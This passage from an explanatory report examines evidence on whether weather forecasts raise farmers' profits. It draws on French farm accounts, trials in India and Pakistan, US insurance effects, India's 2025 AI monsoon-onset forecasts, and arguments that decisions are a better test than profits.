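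The trial also took place under conditions that favored the forecast. The villages had little irrigation, the forecast was unusually accurate in that region, and staff delivered it in person with the backing of an institution that farmers trusted. A recorded call might be less persuasive, but it can reach a whole village. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* reports that the results helped inform government decisions to send such forecasts to more farmers, and 38 million received them in 2025.

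Like the phone trials, this one tested access to a forecast. No village received a less accurate version, so the results can't show how much accuracy contributed. To check for spillovers, the researchers asked untreated farmers in the forecast villages when they expected the monsoon. They found no sign that the forecast had spread, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift of several weeks in those farmers' expectations.

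A trial that measured only average yields would have missed the farmers' response to the forecast. Averaged over all farmers, the forecast changed the land they planted by −0.1 hectares and their spending by $26, both indistinguishable from zero. Yield per hectare didn't change significantly in any of the three groups, because farmers mainly changed how many hectares they planted. The researchers could detect the response only because they had asked farmers what they expected before giving them the forecast.

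Profit is even harder to measure. With 200 villages, counting both the forecast and comparison groups, the margin of error on the average effect was more than $300, about a third of a typical farm's profit. To detect a 10% gain in profit reliably, researchers would need more than 4,000 villages.

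## 2012 to 2026: simulations and accounts of farms in rich countries

Profit was hard to measure in Telangana partly because smallholders rarely keep accounts, but commercial farms in rich countries do. *Costs of Climate Adaptation* (Du Puy and Shrader, 2026) used 25 years of French farm accounts to measure how forecasts affected revenue, costs and profit. Forecasts of extreme heat raised profit that year, but the farms lost at least as much over the next two years. An earlier simulation of Australian wheat farms, which assumed perfect forecasts, found clearer gains.

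### A perfect forecast for Australian wheat

For *Is a 10-day rainfall forecast of value in dry-land wheat cropping?* (2015), a team led by the agricultural scientist Senthold Asseng ran a crop model on four types of soil in Western Australia's wheat belt, using the weather from 1980 to 2006. The simulation assumed that the farmer knew up to ten days ahead whether more than 10 millimetres of rain would fall within three days.

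She could use this forecast at two points in the season. Wheat growers there traditionally wait for the first autumn rain before sowing. With the forecast, she could sow into dry soil just before the rain, which was worth A$10–100 a hectare depending on rainfall and soil, or A$20,000–200,000 on a typical farm of 2,000 hectares. Late in the season, it could help her decide whether to add nitrogen or spray against rust, a fungal disease. This was worth A$10–160 a hectare, but only in seasons with late rain, which were a third of the total. If the forecast added nothing in the other seasons, the average across all seasons would be A$3–53 a hectare.

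The simulation compared perfect knowledge of the next ten days with no knowledge at all. Australian farmers already get 10-day forecasts, and nobody can supply a perfect one, so the gain from improving them must be smaller than these figures. Suppose sowing early earns A$50 a hectare when the rain comes and costs A$100 in lost seed and extra work when it doesn't. Sowing early on a forecast of rain would then be profitable on average only if such forecasts were right more than two-thirds of the time. Asseng said in *Weather Forecasts Increase Farmers’ Profits* that researchers still needed to analyse real forecasts together with farmers' decisions.

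### Forecast errors as a natural experiment

Du Puy and Shrader studied 2,603 real French farms, with real weather and forecasts that were often wrong. The farms earned at least half their sales from cereals and oil crops between 1994 and 2018. The average farm had 145 hectares, annual sales of about €155,000 and a profit of about €87,000, including subsidies. Irrigation reaches only about 6% of French farmland, so few of these farmers could water their crops through a heatwave.

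The study measures extreme heat in degree days above 30 °C. Six hours at 34 °C, for example, count as one degree day, because the temperature is four degrees above the threshold for a quarter of a day. An average season from October to July had 2.4 degree days.

Du Puy and Shrader held the actual weather fixed and varied the forecast. Comparing hot years with cool ones would not show what a forecast is worth, because heat damages crops whether or not anyone predicted it. For example, two seasons might each have three degree days of extreme heat, with one degree day forecast before the first season and two before the second. The heat would do the same direct damage in both, so if farms earned more in the second season, the likely reason is that farmers had prepared for more heat.

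The forecast errors should have little to do with how well a farmer runs her farm, so they can serve as a natural experiment even though nobody assigned them at random. The researchers compared each farm with itself in other years and adjusted for rainfall, regional trends and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. That last adjustment also removes the effect of any national change in crop prices, so the study can't detect the kind of loss that Lave calculated for raisin growers.

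The study's forecasts come from rerunning a modern seasonal model on past years. They are not the bulletins that farmers read at the time, and nobody recorded what each farmer had heard. If the rerun forecasts differed at random from what farmers heard, the study would tend to understate the effect of forecasts. The main analysis uses forecasts issued one to two months ahead, and a second analysis adds forecasts issued up to five months ahead.

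### What farms earned in the year of the forecast

The table shows how revenue, costs and profit changed when the forecast was higher and the weather was the same.

| Change in the forecast | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more degree day of extreme heat | +€1,192† | −€57 | +€2,067† |
| 240 more degree days of moderate warmth | +€9,000 | +€7,400† | +€800 |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

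A one-SD increase in forecast extreme heat, just over one degree day, raised revenue by about 1% and profit by 2–3%, with no detectable rise in costs. Profit rose more than revenue, probably because it includes crops stored but not yet sold. The second row shows the effect of a one-SD increase in forecast warmth below 30 °C, which helps crops grow. Farmers spent and sold more in response, but profit barely changed.

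Farms whose heat forecast was too low earned roughly €3,700 to €4,600 less than farms whose forecast was about right, while farms whose forecast was too high earned about the same as farms with an accurate one. In the frost example, by contrast, every false alarm costs a night of heating. The comparison of heat forecasts covers only the year of the forecast and leaves out any later cost of preparing for heat that never came, so it doesn't show that forecasters should always err on the hot side.

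These results come closer to testing forecast accuracy than the phone trials do. The forecasts were usually too low, averaging 0.4 degree days a season when 2.4 occurred, so a higher forecast was usually more accurate. At the rate in the table, closing the average gap of 1.9 degree days would raise profit by about €4,000, or nearly 5%. This estimate covers only the first year.

### Why small gains are what theory predicts

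Economists often expect a forecast to have almost no effect on profit at the margin, because of a result called the envelope theorem. Suppose the best dose of fertilizer on a field is 100 kilograms a hectare. Near that dose, profit hardly changes, because the last kilogram earns about what it costs. An error of 10 kilograms might cost the farmer €2, one of 20 kilograms €8 and one of 40 kilograms €32.

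A forecast that shifts the best dose by 10 kilograms is therefore worth only €2 a hectare, even if the farmer responds perfectly. Her spending and the value of her harvest both change by much more than that, but the two changes nearly cancel. This is why even a perfect forecast was worth so little to Babcock's cotton farmers, whose best dose hardly changed. For the same reason, a trial can find clear changes in behaviour but no change in profit, even when the forecast is accurate and the farmers use it well.

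The French farms' response to forecasts of moderate warmth fits this prediction, but their response to forecasts of extreme heat doesn't. The theorem applies to small, smooth adjustments, such as spreading a little less fertilizer. About 85% of the extreme heat was far outside the normal range for the date and hour, and some possible responses, such as planting wheat instead of maize, are all-or-nothing. When Du Puy and Shrader separated very unusual heat from more ordinary heat, they found that a forecast of the former raised sales by about €1,700 per degree day, while a forecast of the latter lowered them by about the same amount.

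Another, simpler explanation is that the heat forecasts were much too low, whereas the test assumes that forecasts are right on average. A farmer who believed these forecasts would have prepared for too little heat in most years. Any forecast of more heat would have moved her closer to the right preparation and raised her profit. The result may therefore be better evidence about the quality of the heat forecasts than about the theorem.

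### The bill in the next two years

Du Puy and Shrader then followed the same farms for three more years. The figures show the effect of one extra degree day in the original forecast.

| | Year of the forecast | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | +€1,900† | −€1,800† | −€1,400 | −€300 |
| Costs | −€200 | +€1,000† | +€300 | +€100 |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level. The loss two years later is significant at the 10% level.

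With later years discounted at 10% a year, the net effect is a loss of about €1,100. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of €3,700 to a gain of €1,400. Du Puy and Shrader conclude that the envelope theorem may hold over several years even though it fails in the first. The data are consistent with that, but the interval is wide enough to fit other conclusions too.

They attribute the delayed losses to crop rotation. Farmers grow crops in a planned order so that the soil recovers its nutrients and one crop's pests die out while another is in the field. When forecasts predicted a hot summer, farms planted less sunflower and maize, which suffer in heat, and more wheat, rapeseed and legumes. This protected that year's income but disrupted the rotation. The next year the farms spent more on pesticides and labour, and pesticide spending was still higher the year after that.

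This explanation is plausible, but the shifts in land look too small to account for the change in profit. One extra degree day in the forecast moved about half a hectare out of sunflower and maize on a farm of 145 hectares. For that to raise profit by €2,000, each hectare switched would have to earn about €4,000 more, but the average hectare brought in only about €1,100 of sales. The shifts look too small to explain the €1,000 of extra costs a year later as well. Higher costs also explain only about 40% of the profit lost in the two following years.

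The timing is also awkward. French farmers sow rapeseed in early September and wheat in late October, long before a forecast issued in May or June could tell them about summer heat. Du Puy and Shrader reply that heat forecasts go together with forecasts of a mild autumn, which farmers might use to guess that a hot summer is coming. Yet when they analyzed forecasts from one to five months ahead together, only the latest one had a clear effect on profit. Farmers also changed some sowing dates, but the researchers consider those changes too small to be the main explanation.

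The wheat results add to the doubt. Wheat had one of the clearest gains in output, 1.6% per degree day of forecast heat, although actual heat had no detectable effect on wheat in the same data. A forecast of heat may carry information about other weather that suited wheat and that the researchers did not measure, such as sunshine or humidity. The gain remained when they checked for frost. The forecast was not significantly associated with profit in the two years before it was issued, which is reassuring. The first-year gain is a fairly well-established pattern in the accounts, but it is unclear what farmers did to earn it.

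The gain was also smaller in warmer places. The estimates imply about €3,500 per degree day where the average temperature is 10 °C and about €1,500 where it is 12 °C. Farmers in the hottest areas may already avoid the sensitive crops, so a forecast may affect their decisions less.

If delayed costs are real, every trial that measured profit in a single season could have missed them. A farmer in Telangana who switched to cotton because of the forecast might face more pests or poorer soil the next year, but the trial would have counted only the first harvest. Nobody has followed the farmers in a randomized forecast trial for long enough to find out whether this happens.

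### American maize

Evidence from the United States is thin. In the closest study, *Little evidence of avoided yield loss in US corn*, Miller, Clarke and Mathews (2023) combined maize yields from 2008 to 2021 with the weather and with forecasts one to seven days ahead. On average, they found no evidence that correct forecasts of extreme heat helped farmers avoid losses. They found limited benefits when they allowed the effect to vary with how common irrigation was.

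This may not conflict with the French results. A week's notice is too short to change the crop or the sowing date, and a farmer without irrigation has few other ways to protect maize that is already in the field. In France, too, heat forecasts had no detectable effect on maize output. Miller and colleagues studied yields, so they would also miss any savings by a farmer who responded to a bad forecast by spending less on a crop she expected to lose.

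American farms also keep detailed accounts, but no one seems to have used them in 2025 or 2026 to estimate how more accurate forecasts affect profit. The French study is for now the main evidence of this kind, and it covers one country with a temperate climate.

### Crop insurance and who gains from a better forecast

Many American farmers have subsidized insurance that pays out when their revenue falls below a guaranteed level. *Input Use Decisions with Greater Information on Crop Conditions* (Yu and Hendricks, 2020) models how these farmers would use better forecasts. The more a farmer expects an insurance payment, the less reason she has to protect the crop, because any crop she saves reduces the payment. Economists call this moral hazard.

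Suppose a fungicide costs $40 an acre and saves $60 of maize. An uninsured farmer would always spray. An insured farmer gains the $60 only in a good year, because in a bad year the insurer would have covered the loss. If 30% of years are bad and she has no forecast, spraying brings her $42 an acre on average, $2 more than it costs, so she sprays.

Now a forecast puts the chance of a bad year at 80%. Spraying would earn her only $12 on average, so she doesn't spray. She gains $28, but the insurer expects to pay $48 more, so together they are $20 worse off than without the forecast. In this case a more accurate forecast reduces the harvest and raises the farmer's income, at the expense of the insurer and the taxpayers who subsidize it.

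Farmers do seem to think this way. Yu and Hendricks quote an Ohio farmer who said many neighbours skipped fungicide in the poor 2016 season because, for anyone expecting an insurance claim, "it was a non-recoverable cost".

A forecast of a good year has the opposite effect. If the fungicide cost $45, the insured farmer would not spray without a forecast, because she would expect to keep only $42. If a forecast put the chance of a bad year at only 10%, she would expect to keep $54 and would spray. Yu and Hendricks found that over the long run, forecasts of good years affect spending more than forecasts of bad years do, so better forecasts bring insured farmers' use of inputs closer to that of uninsured farmers. Insurance payments are still likely to rise, because insured farmers cut back in the years when the insurer is already paying.

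The model is deliberately simple. Weather and prices are each either good or bad, and an input adds the same amount to the harvest whatever the weather. The model also takes the farmer's insurance as given, so it leaves out how premiums would adjust to higher payments.

Insurance might help explain why American maize growers gained so little from heat forecasts, although nobody has tested this directly. Bhandari and Miao (2025), in *Climate, Insurance, and Crop Yield*, estimated that insured maize yields were 36–104% more sensitive to excess heat than uninsured yields, as one would expect if insured farmers do less to protect their crops. In France, insurance covered only 17% of farmland in 2023, so most farmers there bear their own losses. Du Puy and Shrader found a similar first-year gain whether or not they counted subsidies and insurance payments.

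## 2025 and 2026: AI forecasts sent to 38 million Indian farmers

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when continuous rain would reach their area. We therefore know which forecasts these farmers were sent, whereas Du Puy and Shrader could not know which ones French farmers had heard. Researchers built the Indian forecasts from two AI weather models and more than a century of rain-gauge records. The forecasts performed well in an unusual year and cost less than three cents a farmer, but nobody has published evidence on whether they raised yields or incomes.

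### What AI weather models changed

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast, which requires a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over a few hours. Training it takes a lot of computing, but each forecast afterwards takes very little, and some AI models run on a desktop computer. The Innovation Commission notes that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, and that Nvidia's FourCastNet produces forecasts 80,000 times faster than traditional methods.

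The 1,380 measures cover many weather variables, altitudes and lead times across the whole globe, so a model can score best on most of them and still be poor at forecasting when the monsoon will reach a district in Bihar. For farmers, the AI models' low computing requirements may matter more than their average accuracy, because researchers can rerun the models over many past years, check how well each one does a particular job in a particular place, and choose accordingly.

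*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), by Masiwal and colleagues, compared how well six AI models forecast the date when the monsoon begins locally in India. All six forecast rain and were open-source or had public data. The team used two of them for the 2025 programme: ECMWF's AIFS, which learns entirely from data, and Google's NeuralGCM, which uses physical equations for large-scale air movements and a neural network for the rest.

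### What a farmer already knows by late June

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team turned these models into an onset forecast. The team counts the monsoon as starting on the first day of a five-day wet spell that is at least as wet as usual for the place, if no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. They ignore rain before the monsoon reaches Kerala, because farmers in focus groups did not think of April and May rain as monsoon rain. Like the rule for the Telangana insurance, this is stricter than using the date of the first rain.

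The weakness of climatology as a reference forecast for onset is that it stays the same all season. In an area around 18°N, climatology gives a 9% chance that onset will come in the week after 26 June. But suppose it is 26 June and the rains have not begun. A farmer can rule out every year in which they had begun by then, so the chance for the coming week is

P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset by 26 June) = 9% / 21% ≈ 42%.

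The researchers give the 9% and the 42%, which together imply the 21%. Out of 100 past years, the rains would have begun by 26 June in about 79, during the following week in nine, and later in 12. A farmer still waiting after 26 June knows that this is one of the 21 years when the rains start later.

Farmers without a forecast in the Telangana trial seem to have updated their expectations this way as early June passed. Forecasters who compare their work with the fixed average take credit for telling farmers something the farmers can see by looking at the sky. Aitken and colleagues therefore required a forecast to beat the updated probabilities, which they call the "evolving expectations" model, before it was sent out. They also used these probabilities as an input to the forecast itself.

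### How the blend works

The AI models cannot forecast this kind of onset on their own. To predict that the monsoon will begin in 30 days, a forecaster has to rule out a long dry spell in the 30 days after that, which takes a 60-day rainfall forecast. No current model has useful skill that far ahead. Historical records can help by showing how often a wet spell at a given time of year has been a false start.

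The researchers fitted a statistical model to past seasons to estimate the probability of onset in each of the next four weeks, and the probability that it comes later. For each week, the model uses the updated historical probability of onset, along with the wettest five days and the driest ten days in each AI forecast. The fitting determines how much weight each input gets. An AI forecast of five wet days can get much more weight when it is for next week than when it is for the fourth week. A predicted wet spell also gets less weight at a time of year when false starts are common.

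The blend was necessary because the AI forecasts were overconfident. The updated historical model, which contains no weather forecast, performed better than NeuralGCM's raw probabilities. Even after the researchers corrected the overconfidence, NeuralGCM did worse on some measures at longer lead times. Texting farmers the AI output directly would have given many of them forecasts worse than their own expectations beyond the first week.

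Each forecast covered a square measuring two degrees, or roughly 200 kilometres, on each side. Rainfall varies a lot over such distances, so an accurate forecast for the square could still be wrong for many farms inside it. The team reduced this problem by choosing 32 squares partly because the onset date varied little within them.

### How accurate it was

In tests on 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score for the week ahead was about 25% better than the fixed average's, but only about 15% better than that of the updated probabilities. The other ten points or so come from knowing that the rains haven't started, which farmers can see for themselves. The 15% is therefore the better guide to what they could learn from a text message.

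Across all four weeks combined, the blend beat the fixed average by 5–10% on the Brier score and by 20–25% on a score that gives partial credit to forecasts that are off by a week. Its advantage over the updated probabilities shrank with lead time but remained at four weeks. In a separate test on the years 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller and lasted to three weeks.

These tests may slightly overstate the blend's accuracy. Both AI models had trained on weather data that included most of the years from 2000 to 2024, and the team had chosen them partly because they did well in the same years. The 2025 forecasts are a cleaner test because the team publicly archived each one when it was made.

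The 2025 monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and the media reported an early monsoon. By 29 May it had stopped moving north, and it did not advance again for more than two weeks. The blend predicted this pause three weeks ahead, and according to the Innovation Commission no other forecast warned farmers of it. The blend scored about 20% better than the fixed average, mostly because the fixed average did so badly that year. The blend itself was about as accurate as in a normal year.

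Farmers who sowed early because the monsoon had reached Kerala could have lost their seedlings in the pause, and the texts gave them a reason to wait. But many farmers would have waited anyway. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that farmers in the Telangana study often heard that the monsoon had reached the tip of India but did nothing until it reached them. The forecast would mainly have given these farmers more time to choose crops or rent land.

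The texts came too late for some farmers. In seven of the 28 squares that received forecasts, the monsoon had already begun by the researchers' definition before the first text went out. The ministry kept texting farmers in each square until IMD, which uses a different definition, declared that the monsoon had covered at least half of it. Aitken and colleagues excluded forecasts sent after onset from their 2025 scores, so the scores measure the forecasting model's performance but don't fully reflect what farmers received.

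### The messages

The ministry already had farmers' phone numbers, so it did not have to recruit anyone. It texted forecasts in five languages to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. About a million farmers in Odisha could also hear the forecast in recorded calls.

The ministry sent the forecasts as probabilities so that each farmer could decide how much risk to take. Precision Development (PxD), the non-profit that ran the Pakistan calls, tested how to word them. PxD (2026) reports that farmers understood "20%, meaning 20 in 100" better than a percentage alone. They also liked seeing "high", "medium" or "low chance" beside the number, and preferred short messages with familiar phrases such as "continuous rainy season".

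The government's main evidence that farmers used the texts is a set of phone surveys. India's Press Information Bureau (PIB) reports that 31–52% of the farmers surveyed adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the forecast. According to IANS, staff at government call centres surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar after the texts had gone out. The figure is believable, but nobody asked similar farmers who hadn't received a text. Farmers change their sowing dates every year depending on the rain, and they may credit the forecast because a government employee is asking.

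### Less than three cents a farmer

Sending the messages cost less than half a cent per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission. Producing the forecast and testing the messages brought the total to about 2.7 cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million for 38 million farmers. Some of that was a one-time cost, and PxD says the government now pays the continuing cost of delivery.

The programme therefore paid for itself if farmers gained an average of 2.7 cents each. That would be the average if one farmer in a thousand gained $27, perhaps by not having to buy seed twice, and the rest gained nothing.

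No survey could detect a gain of 2.7 cents per farmer, which is what the forecasts cost. The Telangana trial covered 200 villages, and its margin of error on farm profit was more than $300. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of villages, so reducing it to 2.7 cents would take about 25 billion villages, and India has fewer than a million. Detecting even a $1 gain, 37 times the cost, would take about 18 million villages.

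An average loss of 2.7 cents per farmer would be just as hard to detect as a gain of that size. Arun Shanker, a plant scientist in Hyderabad quoted in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* (2025), said that farmers who act on a wrong forecast of an early monsoon can lose their seedlings and part of the season, and have to pay to sow again. If one farmer in a thousand lost $27 this way and nobody gained, farmers would lose as much as the government spent.

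Farmers' spending in response to a forecast matters here too. In Telangana, farmers who had expected a late monsoon spent $52 more on extra inputs than their extra harvest was worth. If only one in a thousand of the farmers texted in 2025 had the same result, the average loss across all of them would be about five cents, almost twice the programme's cost per farmer.

The low cost is a good reason to send a forecast if other evidence suggests that it helps more than it harms. But it doesn't show that the forecast helps, because a text with the wrong date would cost just as much to send. The case that farmers gained rests on the forecast's measured skill and on earlier trials, mainly one in Telangana that found clear changes in planting but no gain in profit.

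### What the Odisha trial can measure

The only randomized comparison from the 2025 programme took place in Odisha. The state's phone system couldn't handle calls to every eligible block (an administrative area smaller than a district), so the government chose by lottery which blocks would get them. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports that farmers in 57 blocks were due to get the forecast by recorded call and text, and farmers in 61 blocks by text alone. Researchers surveyed 1,007 farmers in the first group and 1,051 in the second.

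According to the trial registration, Harigaya (2025), *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, the ministry sent texts to farmers in all the blocks. The trial can therefore measure what a call adds to a text, but not what the forecast is worth compared with no forecast. For example, with invented numbers, suppose a third of farmers take in the forecast from a text alone, half do if they also get a call, and each farmer who takes it in gains $6. The text alone is then worth an average of $2 per farmer, and the text and call together are worth $3. The trial would find a gain of $1, a third of what the two messages are worth together. A result of zero could mean either that the forecast was useless or that the text was enough.

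The researchers carried out the first survey, on crop choices and planting dates, in August 2025. They registered the trial only in October, which weakens its list of outcomes as a safeguard against picking favourable results. An update in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) adds a second survey, planned for February 2026, on yields, sales and spending. Unless the researchers expanded the sample, only about a thousand farmers, half the total, would be asked about both sales and spending, which are needed to calculate profit. That is too few to detect a gain of a few dollars. PxD now lists the study as completed but has posted no results.

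The 2024 pilot was better designed to measure a forecast's value. According to PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, the ministry texted IMD's forecast of total seasonal rainfall to 8.6 million farmers in five states, and left out 1,000 to 2,000 randomly chosen farmers in each district for comparison. It also texted a monsoon-onset forecast to 850,000 farmers in Telangana, covering 30% of farmers in some sub-districts and 90% in others. Rudder and Viviano used the same saturation design in Pakistan. The onset forecast came from the Potsdam Institute, as in the Telangana trial, so the pilot did not test the AI blend.

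After the 2024 harvest, survey staff were to visit about 2,500 farmers in Telangana to ask about income and consumption. The results could help show whether the 2022 trial's findings hold when farmers get the forecast by text, without a visit from trusted staff. PxD has not yet posted them and lists the study as ongoing. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of the farmers surveyed by phone found the forecasts useful and 89% wanted more, but these figures measure only farmers' opinions of the forecasts. The pilot's widely quoted total of 9.45 million farmers appears to count about 400,000 people twice because they received both forecasts.

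### The 2026 season and other countries

In May 2026 IMD launched its own AI-based onset forecast, covering 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one territory, mainly in rain-fed areas (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Blocks are much smaller than the squares used in the 2025 forecasts. The forecast gives probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, and the agriculture ministry planned to pass these on to farmers. IMD also began a pilot in Uttar Pradesh that forecasts rainfall on a one-kilometre grid.

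The 2026 season was difficult for the new service. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that on 15 May IMD forecast the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days early. The monsoon arrived late, and *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño* (Sangomla, 2026) reported an official forecast of 90% of average rainfall for the season. Erratic rains in June shortened farmers' time for sowing. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* also complains that local advisories were weak.

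A year like this could show how much an onset forecast is worth, but neither IMD nor the ministry seems to have published how accurate the block forecasts were or what farmers did with them. If they kept the forecasts and the rainfall records, researchers could still check the accuracy, but it is too late to randomize which farmers received the forecasts.

Other countries are following India. The University of Chicago group began work with Ethiopia's weather service in February 2026, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative's *University of Chicago and Ethiopia collaborate to scale AI-based weather forecasts* (2026). One of the first tasks was to agree on what marks the start of Ethiopia's rainy season. J-PAL's *Scaling Agro-met Advisories in Ethiopia* describes a pilot that will add farming advice to the forecasts. Omona's *NiMet, AIM, Partner For Scale to Deliver AI-Powered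 Weather Forecasts to Farmers* (2026) reports a similar agreement in Nigeria. African countries have shorter rainfall records than India's 124 years, but Aitken and colleagues' blend lost little forecast skill when they fitted it to fewer years of Indian data.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed $60 million to bring AI forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years. Most of the groups behind the Indian programme will share the money, according to the foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026). That is 60 cents a farmer, over 20 times the cost per farmer in India, though it also pays for crop-disease forecasts and may cover several seasons. The average gain per farmer needed to break even is still small, but a programme of this size could easily leave some areas without forecasts for a season and measure the difference.

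Ian Scoones, who has long studied farming in Zimbabwe, is sceptical of the whole approach. In *Can AI models help farmers in the face of uncertainty?*, Scoones (2026) argues that AI models process the same data in new ways, and that farmers will always face uncertainties that nobody can put a probability on. The Indian results support part of this, since most of the blend's skill was in the first week or two. But a forecast can be useful without removing uncertainty, and the Indian messages at least showed farmers how uncertain the date was.

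### Standards for farm forecasts

Cheap models also make it easy to produce bad forecasts. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues warned of a "race to the bottom" in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (October 2026). If ministries and funders can't tell good forecasts from bad ones, they will tend to buy the cheapest, and companies that spend money on quality will lose business. Farmers harmed by a poor forecast may ignore a better one, as the coffee growers in Karnataka began to do after false alarms.

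In one of their hypothetical examples, a minister wants to help farmers choose dry days for the harvest. The minister picks a leading global model that scores well on average rainfall error, without knowing that it often predicts a little drizzle on days that turn out dry. The model forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur. In a month with 10 wet days and 20 dry ones, it would forecast rain on more than 20 days, and farmers might see no gap long enough to harvest. Researchers have observed this drizzle bias in several of the best AI models. A simple statistical correction would probably remove much of it if someone checked for it.

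The proposal has four principles:

- Forecasters should publish enough about their tests for an outsider to check them.
- They should compare a forecast with climatology and with free models, using measures that fit the farmer's decision.
- They should test it on data that played no part in building it.
- They should make sure that farmers understand the message and can act on it.

The second principle matters because a weak comparison can make any forecast look good. In another invented case, a government pays millions for a rain forecast that beats climatology by 30%, when free models would have beaten climatology by 45%. The effect is smaller for the Indian blend, whose week-ahead improvement is 25% or 15% depending on the comparison.

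The proposal also warns about "farm-level" forecasts, because there may be no rainfall measurements detailed enough to test them. This raises the question of how IMD is checking its one-kilometre forecasts, though a dense network of gauges and radar might make testing possible. The fourth principle covers misunderstandings, such as farmers who hear "90% chance of rain" as a warning of heavy rain and pay for flood protection they don't need.

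So far this is only a proposal. A group of researchers, companies and weather agencies could agree on the rules and certify forecasts, and the World Meteorological Organization might later take over this work. Several of the people who proposed this also built the Indian forecast, so they would be helping to write the rules for their own product. A certificate would cover the quality of a forecast and, to a lesser extent, of the message, but a ministry would still need a trial to find out whether farmers earn more with the forecast.

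## 2026: whether yields and profits can show what a forecast is worth

Most trials of forecasts have found clear changes in farmers' decisions but no clear gain in profit, and India sent out its 2025 forecasts on the basis of that evidence. Aitken and colleagues, who built those forecasts, argue in their March 2026 paper that profit is the wrong test. They prove, under certain assumptions, that one season's yields or profits cannot generally show how much a forecast is worth, but that a change in farmers' decisions shows it is worth something. Accepting this argument would exempt their own forecast from the hardest test, so the proof's assumptions deserve careful checking.

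### One season of weather

Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood. Precautions cost a farmer $30 and save her $100 if the flood comes, so taking them gains her 0.8 × 100 − 30 = $50 on average. The flood example comes from the paper, but the dollar figures are invented here.

Researchers running a trial observe only one weather outcome. If the flood comes, farmers with the forecast end up $70 ahead of the others, and if it doesn't, they end up $30 behind. Adding farmers doesn't help, because the flood hits either all of them or none. With a million farmers, researchers in a dry year would measure a loss of almost exactly $30, and their confidence interval would exclude the expected gain of $50. In a flood year they would overstate the gain, measuring $70 with the same precision. This is the paper's Proposition 3.

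### A drought warning in a wet year

Proposition 4 is about risk. The proof uses a farmer who buys crop insurance, but the same numbers fit a farmer choosing between two kinds of seed.

| | Income if the rains are good | Income in a drought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seed | $100 | $0 |
| Drought-tolerant seed | $81 | $16 |

In the proof, drought comes one year in ten, and the farmer's well-being is the square root of her income, so an extra dollar matters more when she earns less. Planting ordinary seed every year gives her an average income of $90 and an average well-being of 9, compared with $74.50 and 8.5 for drought-tolerant seed, so she plants ordinary seed when she has no forecast.

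Now she gets a forecast that correctly rules out a drought in eight years out of ten and puts the chance at 50% in the other two. She plants drought-tolerant seed only in those two years. Her average income falls by 30 cents a year, to $89.70, but her score rises to 9.3, so she would pay up to about $5 a year for the forecast.

If researchers ran a trial in a year when the warning came but the rains were good, farmers with the forecast would earn $81 and those without it $100. The researchers would report that the forecast cut income by 19%. Repeating the trial over many years would remove the bad luck, but they would still find an average loss of 30 cents.

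How much this matters depends on the family's other income. With another $100 from elsewhere, the same forecast would be worth only about 20 cents a year to her. With another $200, she would plant ordinary seed even after a warning, so the forecast would be worth nothing. Profit is therefore most misleading for families who depend almost entirely on rain-fed crops.

### From changed decisions to value

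With these numbers, drought-tolerant seed is the farmer's better choice whenever the chance of drought is above 20%. If the forecast gives a 50% chance, and droughts follow half of such warnings, then her switch to that seed is evidence that the forecast has made her better off on average. This holds whether or not the drought comes, and researchers don't need to know her costs, her other income or how much she dislikes risk.

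Proposition 5 shows more generally that the number of farmers who change a decision after one forecast is the minimum number who benefit from the service, because other farmers would have changed their plans after a different forecast. The farmers in Telangana who already expected an average monsoon are an example.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The forecast's probabilities are reliable.
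- It includes everything the farmer believes the forecaster already knows.
- She understands it and makes the choice that is best for her.
- Her choice doesn't affect other farmers' incomes.
- She is never indifferent between two choices, since she might then switch for no gain.

Proposition 6 shows that decisions also make a better statistical test than profits. A forecast can change a farmer's profit only by changing what she does, and floods, pests and prices then add noise. Profit is therefore a noisier signal than the decision in Blackwell's sense, so for any test that uses profits, some test that uses decisions does at least as well. This holds only if researchers record every decision the forecast might affect. If they ask only about seed and she responds by hiring fewer workers, her profit may reflect a change that their survey missed.

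The Telangana trial shows how large the difference in precision can be. The last column below uses the standard errors that Burlig and colleagues report to give the smallest average effect that a trial of that size would detect four times out of five.

| | Average in comparison villages | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Food spending per person per month | $13.22 | 9% |
| Land planted | 2.12 hectares | 15% |
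| Spending on inputs | $1,443 | 19% |
| Farm profit | $971 | 46% |

Burlig and colleagues would have needed about ten times as many villages to measure profit as precisely as land. Before the trial, they calculated that it could detect a 15% change in fertilizer use, but they made no such calculation for profit.

Average decisions can also hide farmers' response to a forecast, as they did in Telangana. But a forecast that corrects both optimists and pessimists should make farmers' choices more similar. Researchers could therefore look for a narrower spread in the land planted, even if they hadn't asked farmers beforehand what they expected.

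### How many farmers a profit trial needs

The usual formula for the number of farmers in each group of a trial is

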